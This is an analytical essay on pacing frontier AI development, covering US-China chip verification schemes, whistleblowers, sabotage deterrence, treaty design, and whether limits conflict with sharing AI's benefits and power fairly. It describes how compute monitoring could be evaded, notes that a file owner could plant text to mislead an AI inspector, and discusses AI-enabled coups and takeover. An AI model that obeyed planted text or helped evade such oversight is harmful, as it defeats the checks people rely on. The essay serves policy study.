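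Chips are easier to hide than buildings. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China, starts with chips. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into data centres that both can audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Controlling new chips is fairly easy because only a few companies can design AI chips, but existing chips have already spread, some illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

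The danger from a hidden stock of chips depends on how fast methods improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If everyone else stopped and a hidden project kept up that rate, it would catch up in a little over two years with a tenth of the leader's compute, or in about four and a half years with a hundredth. If methods improved tenfold a year, those times would fall to one year and two years. A small project would normally find new methods more slowly than the whole field, but AI research agents could make up some of the difference.

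### Checking what the chips do

Within one country, auditors can work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. The AI Futures Project thinks such auditors, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for a domestic limit. If the penalties were harsh, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough even without auditors. Secure hardware could strengthen the checks through attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software it ran. A company is unlikely to break open its own chips to forge such records.

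A foreign government might do that, or tamper with the chips in the factory. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft, Machine Intelligence Research Institute) therefore proposes a system in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. It relies on network taps, simple devices that copy the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world.

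Each tap turns the data into a hash and signs it. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the data, while the data centre's owner keeps the originals. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers on the site. Three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the original calculations and compare their results. If the results agree, the system releases only a short answer in a format both countries approved beforehand.

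Random checks can catch a country that cheats repeatedly, even if inspectors check only a small share of jobs. Suppose they repeat one job in 1,000 and always recognise a forbidden one when they repeat it. A country that ran 5,000 forbidden jobs would have a 0.7% chance of escaping notice. But permitted jobs can also fail the check, because of a hardware fault or a mistake in the inspection software. If a data centre runs a million jobs a day and one permitted job in 10,000 would fail the check, inspectors will get a false alarm about every ten days. Cankaya wants the two countries to agree in advance on how to investigate such alarms, since a country that cheated could blame every failed check on a fault, and its rival could make an accusation whenever a real fault occurred.

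The repeated calculation also has to match the original exactly. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the chip type, the software and how many requests they process together, so the owner has to record all of these. Cankaya thinks existing parts would be enough to build the system, and wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

Engineers are now testing parts of a verification system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines taps and repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running racks of H100s that a government-funded team tries to fool, and the team publishes both its successes and its failures. The field is still tiny, and *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about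 40 people attended a workshop on what to build first.

Another possibility is to refit chips so that they can run models but not train them. The AI Futures Project considers this a promising way to set up an international agreement quickly, but engineers would have to develop the refit first. Refitting would be better for enforcing a halt to training than for enforcing a limit on automated research. A research agent is a running model, so agents on refitted chips could still write code, plan experiments and generate training data for use elsewhere.

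### Checking which model does the research

Inspectors can easily check whether a model is on an approved list by comparing hashes of its weights. It is much harder to tell what the model is doing. Cankaya regards the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the most difficult violation to detect.

A waiting period like the one in SB 27 is hard to verify because the company may use its new model for customers and safety work but not for research, so finding the model on its chips would not prove a violation. A research cap is also hard to verify, since someone has to sort the jobs into research and everything else. For this reason Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the share of compute used for training, would be enough to catch a determined state.

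AI inspectors could read far more records than people can. In one design Cankaya describes, a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The AI Futures Project adds that an AI inspector's memory can be wiped afterwards, so it could examine secrets that a human inspector would remember. But the owner of the files could plant text to mislead the AI, and researchers don't yet know how to prevent that reliably.

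### Finding out what people know

Because sensors can't detect ideas, an inspector who wants to know whether a country is secretly developing better AI methods has to rely on people, through interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal those people are.

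The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people work on it. If each of 200 people has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A project that gives most of its research to AI agents needs fewer people, so it has fewer potential whistleblowers.

Carlsmith warns that a government would need a frightening amount of surveillance to be confident that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research. An agreement that limits chips and tightens the limit as methods improve would be much less intrusive, but it would leave a gap that grows every year.

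### How far ahead is the United States?

American opponents of a limit usually worry about China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, because authoritarian governments would otherwise shape the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression. On this view, a limit that applied only to American companies would let China take the lead.

The AI Futures Project replies that a domestic limit would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. The next table shows how long the American lead would last if a 15% research cap slowed American companies to a third of their present speed. It uses the project's estimates that the lead is now four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. In one column China has to rely on its own research, and in the other it keeps up its present speed despite having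 less to copy.

| American lead now | If the US stops | US at a third of its speed, China on its own | US at a third of its speed, China at its present speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | China never catches up | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 36 months | 9 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |

The longest times go with the shorter leads because, if China would need a full year to cover a four-month lead, its own research must be slow. The truth probably lies between the last two columns, since Chinese companies would still have American models to copy but would have less to learn from them as the gap closed. The table assumes that neither country speeds up. If China automated its research while American companies kept to a cap, the lead could disappear sooner.

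China's shortage of chips makes that harder. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even if Colossus 2 could use only 15% of its capacity for research, that would be about twice Horinger's total capacity. Feith, in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. But a comparison of two sites leaves out China's other data centres, chips its companies rent abroad, and smuggled chips.

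The figures suggest that the United States could slow down for perhaps a year without falling behind, but not for several. The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion and suggests that American companies could speed up again if China were about to overtake them. To use that option, American officials would need to know how good China's unreleased models were. They would also be ending the limit just as AI became more dangerous.

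### When restraint is worth its cost

Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will.

In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. In the last case, the world that follows is about halfway between what the two countries want. A country that expects its rival to race has good reason to race too. If it expects its rival to go slowly, racing would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

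Whether that is worth it depends on how bad the country thinks a world led by its rival would be. If extinction has a value of 0, a world led by the country has a value of 1, and a world led by its rival has a value of v, then racing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Restraint is better if v is more than about 0.11. On these numbers, even a government that thinks a rival-led world would be only an eighth as good as one it led itself should hold back if its rival does. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would still race, as Carlsmith acknowledges.

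Delay also does harm, because people keep dying of causes that safe superintelligence might cure, and humanity remains exposed to other catastrophes. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. Under ideal conditions, another year of delay would therefore need to reduce the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Carlsmith expects the first few years to achieve this comfortably, since researchers would make the easiest safety discoveries then, but later years might not do so.

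A single company can hold back without anyone's permission, but unless it is willing to fall behind, it can do so only for as long as its lead lasts. Irving, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks the danger is now great enough for a company to stop anyway, partly because others would then find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz doesn't go that far, but he was less sure after the summer's security failures.

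Carlsmith is more hopeful about limits within one country, because a neutral regulator can examine each company's secrets without passing them to competitors. Between rival countries, protecting secrets becomes a serious obstacle. If the United States wanted permission to train its next model, it would have to show its safety case to an international body whose staff might report to Beijing. A secret Chinese project could then use any methods that leaked. Sealed computers like those in Cankaya's design might help, but they are better suited to answering yes-or-no questions than to judging a long argument about safety. Carlsmith thinks an international limit could last at least a few years and is worth serious effort, but has strong doubts about one lasting decades.

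### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a major power would sabotage any project that seemed about to give its rival control over everyone else. It might secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a power supply or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. If every country expected this, none would try to race ahead. They called the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they proposed that countries explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

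The threat of sabotaging a rival's AI project requires no treaty or trusted inspector, which Carlsmith counts as an advantage. But Carlsmith considers the arrangement dangerously unstable, because it works only while countries can't defend their projects against sabotage. An attack could also start a war between great powers.

Recursive self-improvement also makes an attack hard to time. A company could automate its research inside existing data centres, which would look much the same from outside. A rival might therefore attack too late, or attack a harmless project. Destroying the chips wouldn't destroy the methods, and the company could copy its weights elsewhere within hours.

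Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects several views on how AI affects the risk of war. James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence will not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other. If he is right, a country that loses the AI race can still defend itself, so it has less reason to attack. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would also risk nuclear retaliation.

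Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before powerful AI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other. This is an argument against any slowdown, since a limit would prolong that period. But it depends on the uncertainty easing once powerful AI arrives, and during an intelligence explosion, a government's knowledge of its rival could be out of date within weeks.

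### How an agreement would end

Finke examined major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their termination rules mostly deal with countries that want to leave.

Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries to limit the compute used in training. During its five-year term, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

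This design lets countries start before they agree on what would count as safe. But the agreement has a fixed end date, and Finke acknowledges that companies might build up resources for a rapid expansion if they expected it to lapse. Finke set the notice period for leaving at four months because the fastest builders need that long for a new data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began one. But the United States and China already have large data centres, so either could leave and start a forbidden training run on the day its notice ran out.

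Earlier treaties suggest that countries use their right to leave. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many countries still don't recognise that withdrawal. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

An agreement that pauses software progress but breaks down after several years could be more dangerous than none, because the supply of chips would keep growing during the pause. Under Plan A, the pause would begin around 2030. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that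 would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

Plan A would enforce a deal between the United States and China by letting each country destroy the other's chips. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted messages. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

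Forethought doubts that this would work. The victim would have to detect the violation and destroy the data centres very quickly, because a delay of even a few days could let the cheat finish its intelligence explosion or copy its models to safety. The victim would also have to be willing to act. Just as fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, the expectation of losing its own data centres would discourage China from destroying American ones. To prevent a quick recovery, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might be most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide, which would remove the hesitation but would also mean that no person decided whether to bomb another country's property.

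*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A explains in detail how the two countries would monitor and threaten each other, but barely explains how they would make decisions together. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres don't necessarily make the situation stable, and that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own.

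Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite arrangement, where countries stop adding chips and improve software slowly. This would leave less compute for a sudden race, and governments could add chips later if that proved safer. But better software is easier to steal than a data centre, and Forethought thinks models that gain ability from more compute may be easier to keep safe.

### The staff letter and the Manchester Compact

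On July 28, 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed, told critics that the slowdown he has in mind would be temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed because he sees a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction.

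The letter's main request is easier to accept than a limit because governments can fund verification research before they agree on what to verify. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes such research among measures meant to be cheap or useful even if automated AI research never takes off. Samuel Hammond, another participant in the debate that Mowshowitz collected, would first use the Defense Production Act to get American companies to coordinate, then deal with China. His approach could start sooner, but the tools for inspecting China might then come too late.

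On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Unlike the 20 countries that called for control of frontier AI in September, the G20 includes both the United States and China. The wording would probably have to be general for both to sign, and compliance with a promise to keep humans in control would be very hard to verify unless the promise came with a limit on something measurable, such as compute. Burnham has indicated that Britain will put international principles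 ahead of its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so British law may have to wait for the negotiations.

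## Do such limits conflict with sharing AI's benefits and power equally?

Under the limits described so far, two governments and a few companies would make most of the decisions, and everyone else would live with the results. Someone who wants AI to benefit people equally could therefore distrust a limit even if it worked. How far that distrust is justified depends on the kind of equality and the kind of limit.

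### Three egalitarian aims

One aim of sharing AI's benefits and power equally is equal access, so that people everywhere can afford to use capable models. Another is sharing the income fairly, so that the profits don't all go to the companies' owners. The last is giving people a say in how fast AI develops and what people use it for.

A person can have access to AI, income from it or influence over it without having the other two. A free chatbot gives a student in Lagos access to a model but no income from it and no influence over it. A citizen who receives a yearly dividend from an AI company gets some of the income but may still have no influence.

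### The argument that limits concentrate power

The case that limits conflict with equality has three steps:

1. A limit holds only if few people are able to break it.
2. The weights, chips and methods needed to break it must therefore stay with a few companies or governments.
3. Those few gain power over everyone else.

If a single breach is enough to ruin a limit, the limit can work only if few people are able to break it. Other rules can work even when many people could break them. Almost anyone can steal, but laws against theft work fairly well because one theft does limited damage. Suppose each developer that could break a rule has a 1% chance of doing so unnoticed in a given year. With five such developers, the chance that at least one does is about 5%, and with 500 it is over 99%. If the breach puts a dangerous model's weights on the internet, 500 developers are far too many. If it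 means that a startup with a thousandth of the leader's chips does some forbidden research, the limit can survive many breaches.

Such limits don't require weights, chips and methods all to stay with a few groups. A developer needs both chips and methods to build a frontier model, so controlling one of them may be enough. If inspectors can find every large stock of chips, methods can spread without making the limit much easier to break. The chips can also have many owners, as long as they are in data centres that inspectors can visit. This approach works less well as methods improve, because smaller stocks of chips become dangerous.

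How much power the holders gain depends on how they may use what they hold. A company with the only copy of a model gains a lot of power if it can use the model in secret, but much less if it has to sell access to everyone and can't use the model for its own research.

### Which limits shut people out

| Limit | Must the means to break it stay with a few? | Effect on access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
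| Secrecy and export controls | Yes | Followers, users of open models and many poorer countries lose out | The companies and governments that hold the secrets |
| Research ban | Increasingly, as methods improve | Existing models stay available, but nobody gets better ones | In the MIRI treaty, the United States and China each have a veto |
| Capability ceiling | Only large stocks of chips matter at first | Followers can catch up with the leader | Whoever sets the ceiling |
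| Compute cap | Only large stocks of chips matter at first | Customers may get more compute | The leading companies' home governments |
| Waiting period | Only large stocks of chips matter at first | The public may get a model before researchers use it | The leading companies' home governments |

Of these limits, information controls conflict most directly with equal access. An open model lets hospitals and universities adapt it to a local language and keep using it whatever a foreign company or government decides. Without one, they depend on a supplier that can cut them off. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was an extreme case because it excluded people by nationality.

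Open weights alone don't make access equal. Holding a trillion-parameter model in memory, at one byte per parameter, takes at least 13 H100 chips. At around $30,000 each, the chips cost about $400,000. Most users in poor countries would have to rent the model from a company that owns the chips, although several companies could compete to offer it.

Export controls on chips can exclude whole countries. The abandoned 2025 rule on model weights would also have capped chip sales to more than 100 countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, while exempting 18 allies. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China about safety. Controls aimed at China alone would exclude far fewer people than the 2025 rule, but chips can reach China through other countries, which puts officials under pressure to widen the controls.

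A research cap can improve access to AI because a company has to find another use for the chips it can no longer use for research. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, about 2.7 times as much. The company would probably sell the extra capacity to the highest bidders, but a government could reserve part of it for people who can't pay. Reserving a fifth of the increase would set aside 6.4% of the company's compute, about a third of what all its customers had before the cap.

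The AI Futures Project's proposed customer minimum would have a similar effect. A company could meet the project's separate safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofits that study AI safety. Those researchers would no longer depend on the company's staff to investigate its models.

A waiting period improves access only if the company has to release the model during the wait, as Patel proposes. Such a rule would also affect how much say the public has. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel's worry that companies may stop releasing stronger models because they fear a backlash. Patel thinks AI may be only a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If companies hid their stronger models until then, voters would have little chance to respond beforehand. Brinton makes a similar point about transparency, and thinks companies could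 follow a rule requiring them to release models first without severely reducing their revenue.

A high enough threshold, such as SB 27's $1 billion spending test, can exempt small companies from most of these limits. But exempting them doesn't help them catch up, because a percentage cap still lets companies with more chips do more research.

### Compared with no limit at all

An unrestricted intelligence explosion could concentrate power far more than these limits would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, warns of a human takeover, in which whoever controls superintelligent AI uses it to seize power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who could abandon them. A loyal automated army and civil service would remove that dependence, and a leading AI company might be able to build such an army itself.

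Economic power could concentrate without violence. If AI replaces most human labour, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital and land, who are already a small minority. A company or country with an early lead in AI could also buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value.

The trend in compute supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, covers a forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. Nobody had imposed a limit at the time of this forecast.

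An explosion also makes a given lead more valuable. If the leader is six months ahead and the software level doubles every two months, the leader's software is eight times as good as its rival's. If a cap makes each doubling take six months and the lead stays the same, the leader's software is only twice as good. A cap on the leader would probably shorten the lead too, since followers would have less reason to slow down.

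A slower pace matters most for the public's say in decisions, because elections, court cases and treaties can't speed up much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the last century happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. At that pace, voters who choose a government every four years would see 40 years' worth of change between elections.

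A government could use its power over AI to give itself exclusive access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that a few officials could use AI with superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion and weapons design to prepare a coup. They want AI projects to share frontier systems with several stakeholders and to check those systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A limit that merged all the leading companies into one secret national project would go against most of this advice.

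A legislature, a court and an opposition party could all use a model through a secure connection, so this kind of sharing doesn't require open weights. More users would still mean more chances for distillation, but none of them would need a copy that thieves could steal.

Compared with having no limit, a compute cap or a release-first wait probably reduces the concentration of power, because it slows the leader and lets others use what the leader has. Secrecy neither slows the leader nor gives others access. If a government kept methods and weights from spreading but left the leader free to automate its research, the gap between the leader and everyone else could grow even faster than with no limit.

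### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent for asking most countries to give up a powerful technology is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to share it. All members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

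About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Other factors, including protection by nuclear-armed allies, also discouraged countries from building weapons. Still, the treaty shows that many governments will accept an unequal rule if they get something in return and their neighbours accept it too.

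Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty disagree about whether they got what they were promised. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly through cuts by the United States and Russia. But all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons, and the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and no penalty for failing to do it. In 2017, partly out of frustration, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

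The promise of peaceful access has also caused disputes. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming a group to restrict sales of sensitive technology. Many developing countries complained that these restrictions took back part of what the treaty had promised. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had never joined the treaty.

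Peaceful access would be easier to offer in AI than in nuclear power. A company can sell a model's answers without handing over the weights, and can cut off a customer who misuses the model. But this would also make the customer country more dependent on its supplier, which can shut off an online model immediately, whereas a reactor keeps running after a dispute, at least until it needs fuel.

In AI, the equivalent of nuclear disarmament would be for the leading powers to restrain themselves. The nuclear treaty required other countries to give up weapons immediately in return for disarmament later. An AI agreement could reverse this order. The United States and China would cap research first, and other countries would be asked to accept limits on large data centres only after that. Those limits could lapse if either leader broke the cap. Export controls are even more unequal than the nuclear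 treaty, since they restrain followers without committing the leader to ever slow down.

### Sharing the benefits by treaty

A benefit-sharing treaty could promise money, computing power or use of the best models to countries that accept limits. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has a similar arrangement for minerals on the deep seabed. It declares them the common heritage of mankind and creates an international authority to license mining and share the proceeds. The original text also obliged mining companies to transfer technology, but rich countries objected, and a 1994 agreement removed that obligation. The United States has not ratified the convention. Nobody has begun commercial mining under the convention, so the authority has had no proceeds to share.

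Governments agreed more readily to share future money than to share technology, and an AI treaty would probably meet the same resistance to sharing technology. Guaranteed computing time may be a workable compromise, because it is more useful to a poor country than a promise of distant profits and reveals less to a rival than model weights or methods would.

### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could also promise in advance to share extreme profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a binding contract under which a company would give away part of its profits once they reached a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. In its illustrative version, the company gives away a larger share of each higher band of profit, as with income tax brackets.

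| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If x is the company's profit as a percentage of world output, and lies between 1 and 10, the payment as a percentage of world output is

0.009 + 0.2·(x − 1)

A company with profits of 2% of world output would pay 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profit. The bracket below contributes 0.009 percentage points of that. O'Keefe and colleagues also work out the payment for a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. The company would pay $488 billion, or about $49 for each of 10 billion people.

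The clause would raise little at lower profits. World output is now around $120 trillion, so a company with $600 billion in profit would owe 1% of its profit above $120 billion. That is $4.8 billion, or about 60 cents per person worldwide. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after extreme concentration has already happened, and argues for sharing the gains earlier.

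The brackets also apply to each company separately. One company with profits of 3% of world output would pay 0.409% of world output. Three companies with profits of 1% each would pay 0.027% in total, about a fifteenth as much, although their combined profit is the same. If several companies share the AI market, the clause could raise very little even when AI dominates the economy. A government could avoid this by taxing the industry's total profit.

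High rates could discourage investment. Suppose a project earns 20% a year before tax and the company pays 25% tax on what is left after its donation. Without the clause, the company keeps 15%. In the 50% bracket it keeps 7.5%, which may be too little to justify a risky project. This partly helps anyone who wants to slow AI, but the clause would discourage a new factory or hospital as much as a larger training run. It would also have this effect only after the company had become enormous.

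O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company's directors can lawfully sign the clause because huge profits are unlikely, which makes its expected cost low. That argument has become weaker. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has been describing a total addressable market of $30 trillion as it prepares to sell shares to the public. That figure measures possible sales, not profit, but a company that takes it seriously can no longer treat the clause's expected cost as close to zero.

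Companies can also go back on such promises. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the "capped-profit" company set up in 2019 by OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any returns above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead. A contract with an outside organisation would be harder to undo, but that organisation would need to be strong enough to sue one of the richest companies in the world.

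### Public ownership

In one variant of the Windfall Clause, a company whose profits or market value passed a threshold would issue shares to a nonprofit instead of paying cash. Governments could similarly take stakes in AI companies on behalf of their citizens. Amodei fears an economy stuck with both rapid growth and extreme inequality in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He suggests a universal basic income, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, and mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments.

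How much each person would gain from a public stake in AI companies depends on who counts as the public. If the leading AI companies were worth $10 trillion, a 10% stake would be worth $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per American and $120 per person if shared worldwide. National ownership would reduce inequality within the United States but widen the gap with countries that have no AI companies. Wider share ownership, as in Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, would help people who can afford to buy shares.

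Public ownership might also make a government a worse regulator, because a state that owned a tenth of an AI company would lose money by slowing it down.

### Can money replace a say?

Sharing the income from AI is easier than sharing control of it, so companies and governments may offer people income instead of control. A secure income could be most of what people want if their main worry is losing their job. Amodei says people also need meaning, purpose and agency, and considers these ultimately more important.

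Income without power may not last. Ordinary people have some ability to defend what they receive, because workers can strike and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, people would lose much of that leverage, and could do little if the AI's owners stopped the payments. They also couldn't use their income to buy back political control from owners who didn't need their money, whereas people who kept political control could vote for an income later.

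O'Keefe and colleagues would give the public some control over how the money is spent, for example by electing the people who distribute it or letting individuals challenge their decisions in court. The public would still have no say over how fast the company automates its research or whose instructions its models follow. Voting shares would come closer to providing that control, especially if many countries held them.

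*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power will be feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. Each side has a reason to insure itself against losing as long as nobody knows who will win, but the winner would have much less to gain from an agreement. A limit that delayed the explosion by a year could therefore help equality even if it did nothing else, provided governments used the year to negotiate.

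### Who pays for delay?

The most serious egalitarian objection to slowing AI is that delay hurts the sick and the poor most. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay could mean about 6 million more deaths. Many poor people can't wait for better treatments because they lack the good doctors and savings that rich people can rely on in the meantime.

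The actual harm from a one-year limit would probably be smaller. People could go on using existing models for medical research, and a compute cap might give them more computing time. Regulation also delays new drugs. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he proposes reforms such as accepting computer simulations in place of some tests. Such reforms could save more time than a short limit would add. But the limit would still add some delay, so if AI were safe, patients would be better off with the reforms and no limit.

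Faster discovery doesn't guarantee that poor people benefit quickly. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in 1996 at more than $10,000 per patient a year. Most Africans who needed them didn't get them until well into the 2000s, after cheap generic versions and foreign aid arrived, and millions died in the meantime. A promise to make AI's medical discoveries affordable could matter as much to the poor as how soon they are made.

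Delay can also help poor people by giving them time to adjust. The AI Futures Project lists the search for economic solutions to job loss as one reason to slow down. If superintelligence carries a serious risk of catastrophe, poor people bear that risk too, though they had no say in taking it.

### Equality by holding everyone back

Some philosophers doubt there is any value in reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Suppose the leading country's AI has a capability of 100 and everyone else's has 40. Capping capability at 50 would cut the gap from 60 to 10, but nobody would have a better model than before.

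The objection is strong for access and income. A farmer with a poor model gains nothing when a distant company has to use a worse model than it otherwise would. The objection is much weaker for power, because power depends on relative strength. A country whose AI scores 40 for capability is safer against a neighbour at 50 than against one at 100, even though its own AI hasn't improved. Holding back the leader can therefore make others better off when the leader might use its advantage against them.

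### Do limits protect the leading companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". He argues that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), and that such rules would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

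Fixed compliance costs do fall harder on small companies. If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a startup with $100 million spends half. Whether the startup has to comply depends on the law's threshold. One based only on training compute could apply to the startup, since a run of 10^25 operations on H100s costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour and typical efficiency, which many startups can afford. A threshold of $1 billion in research spending would exclude nearly all startups.

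High thresholds exempt smaller models from the rules. This addresses Sacks's objection, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The conflict is less severe for recursive self-improvement because the largest companies have most of the chips and are furthest along in automating research.

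Karpf thinks the unregulated race is likely to produce terrible outcomes, but points out that Anthropic is winning it. A limit that froze the companies' current ranking could benefit the leader. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself or that Amodei should decide the pace.

This charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Compulsory audits would be a small burden for the leader and could keep new rivals out. A waiting period would hurt the leader more, because it would delay the use of its best model and give followers time to catch up. A capability ceiling would remove most of the leader's advantage. If Anthropic wanted only to protect its position, it would have little reason to ask for a waiting period. The best answer to Karpf is to have an elected legislature set the rules and an independent agency enforce them, because Anthropic's motives would then matter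 less.

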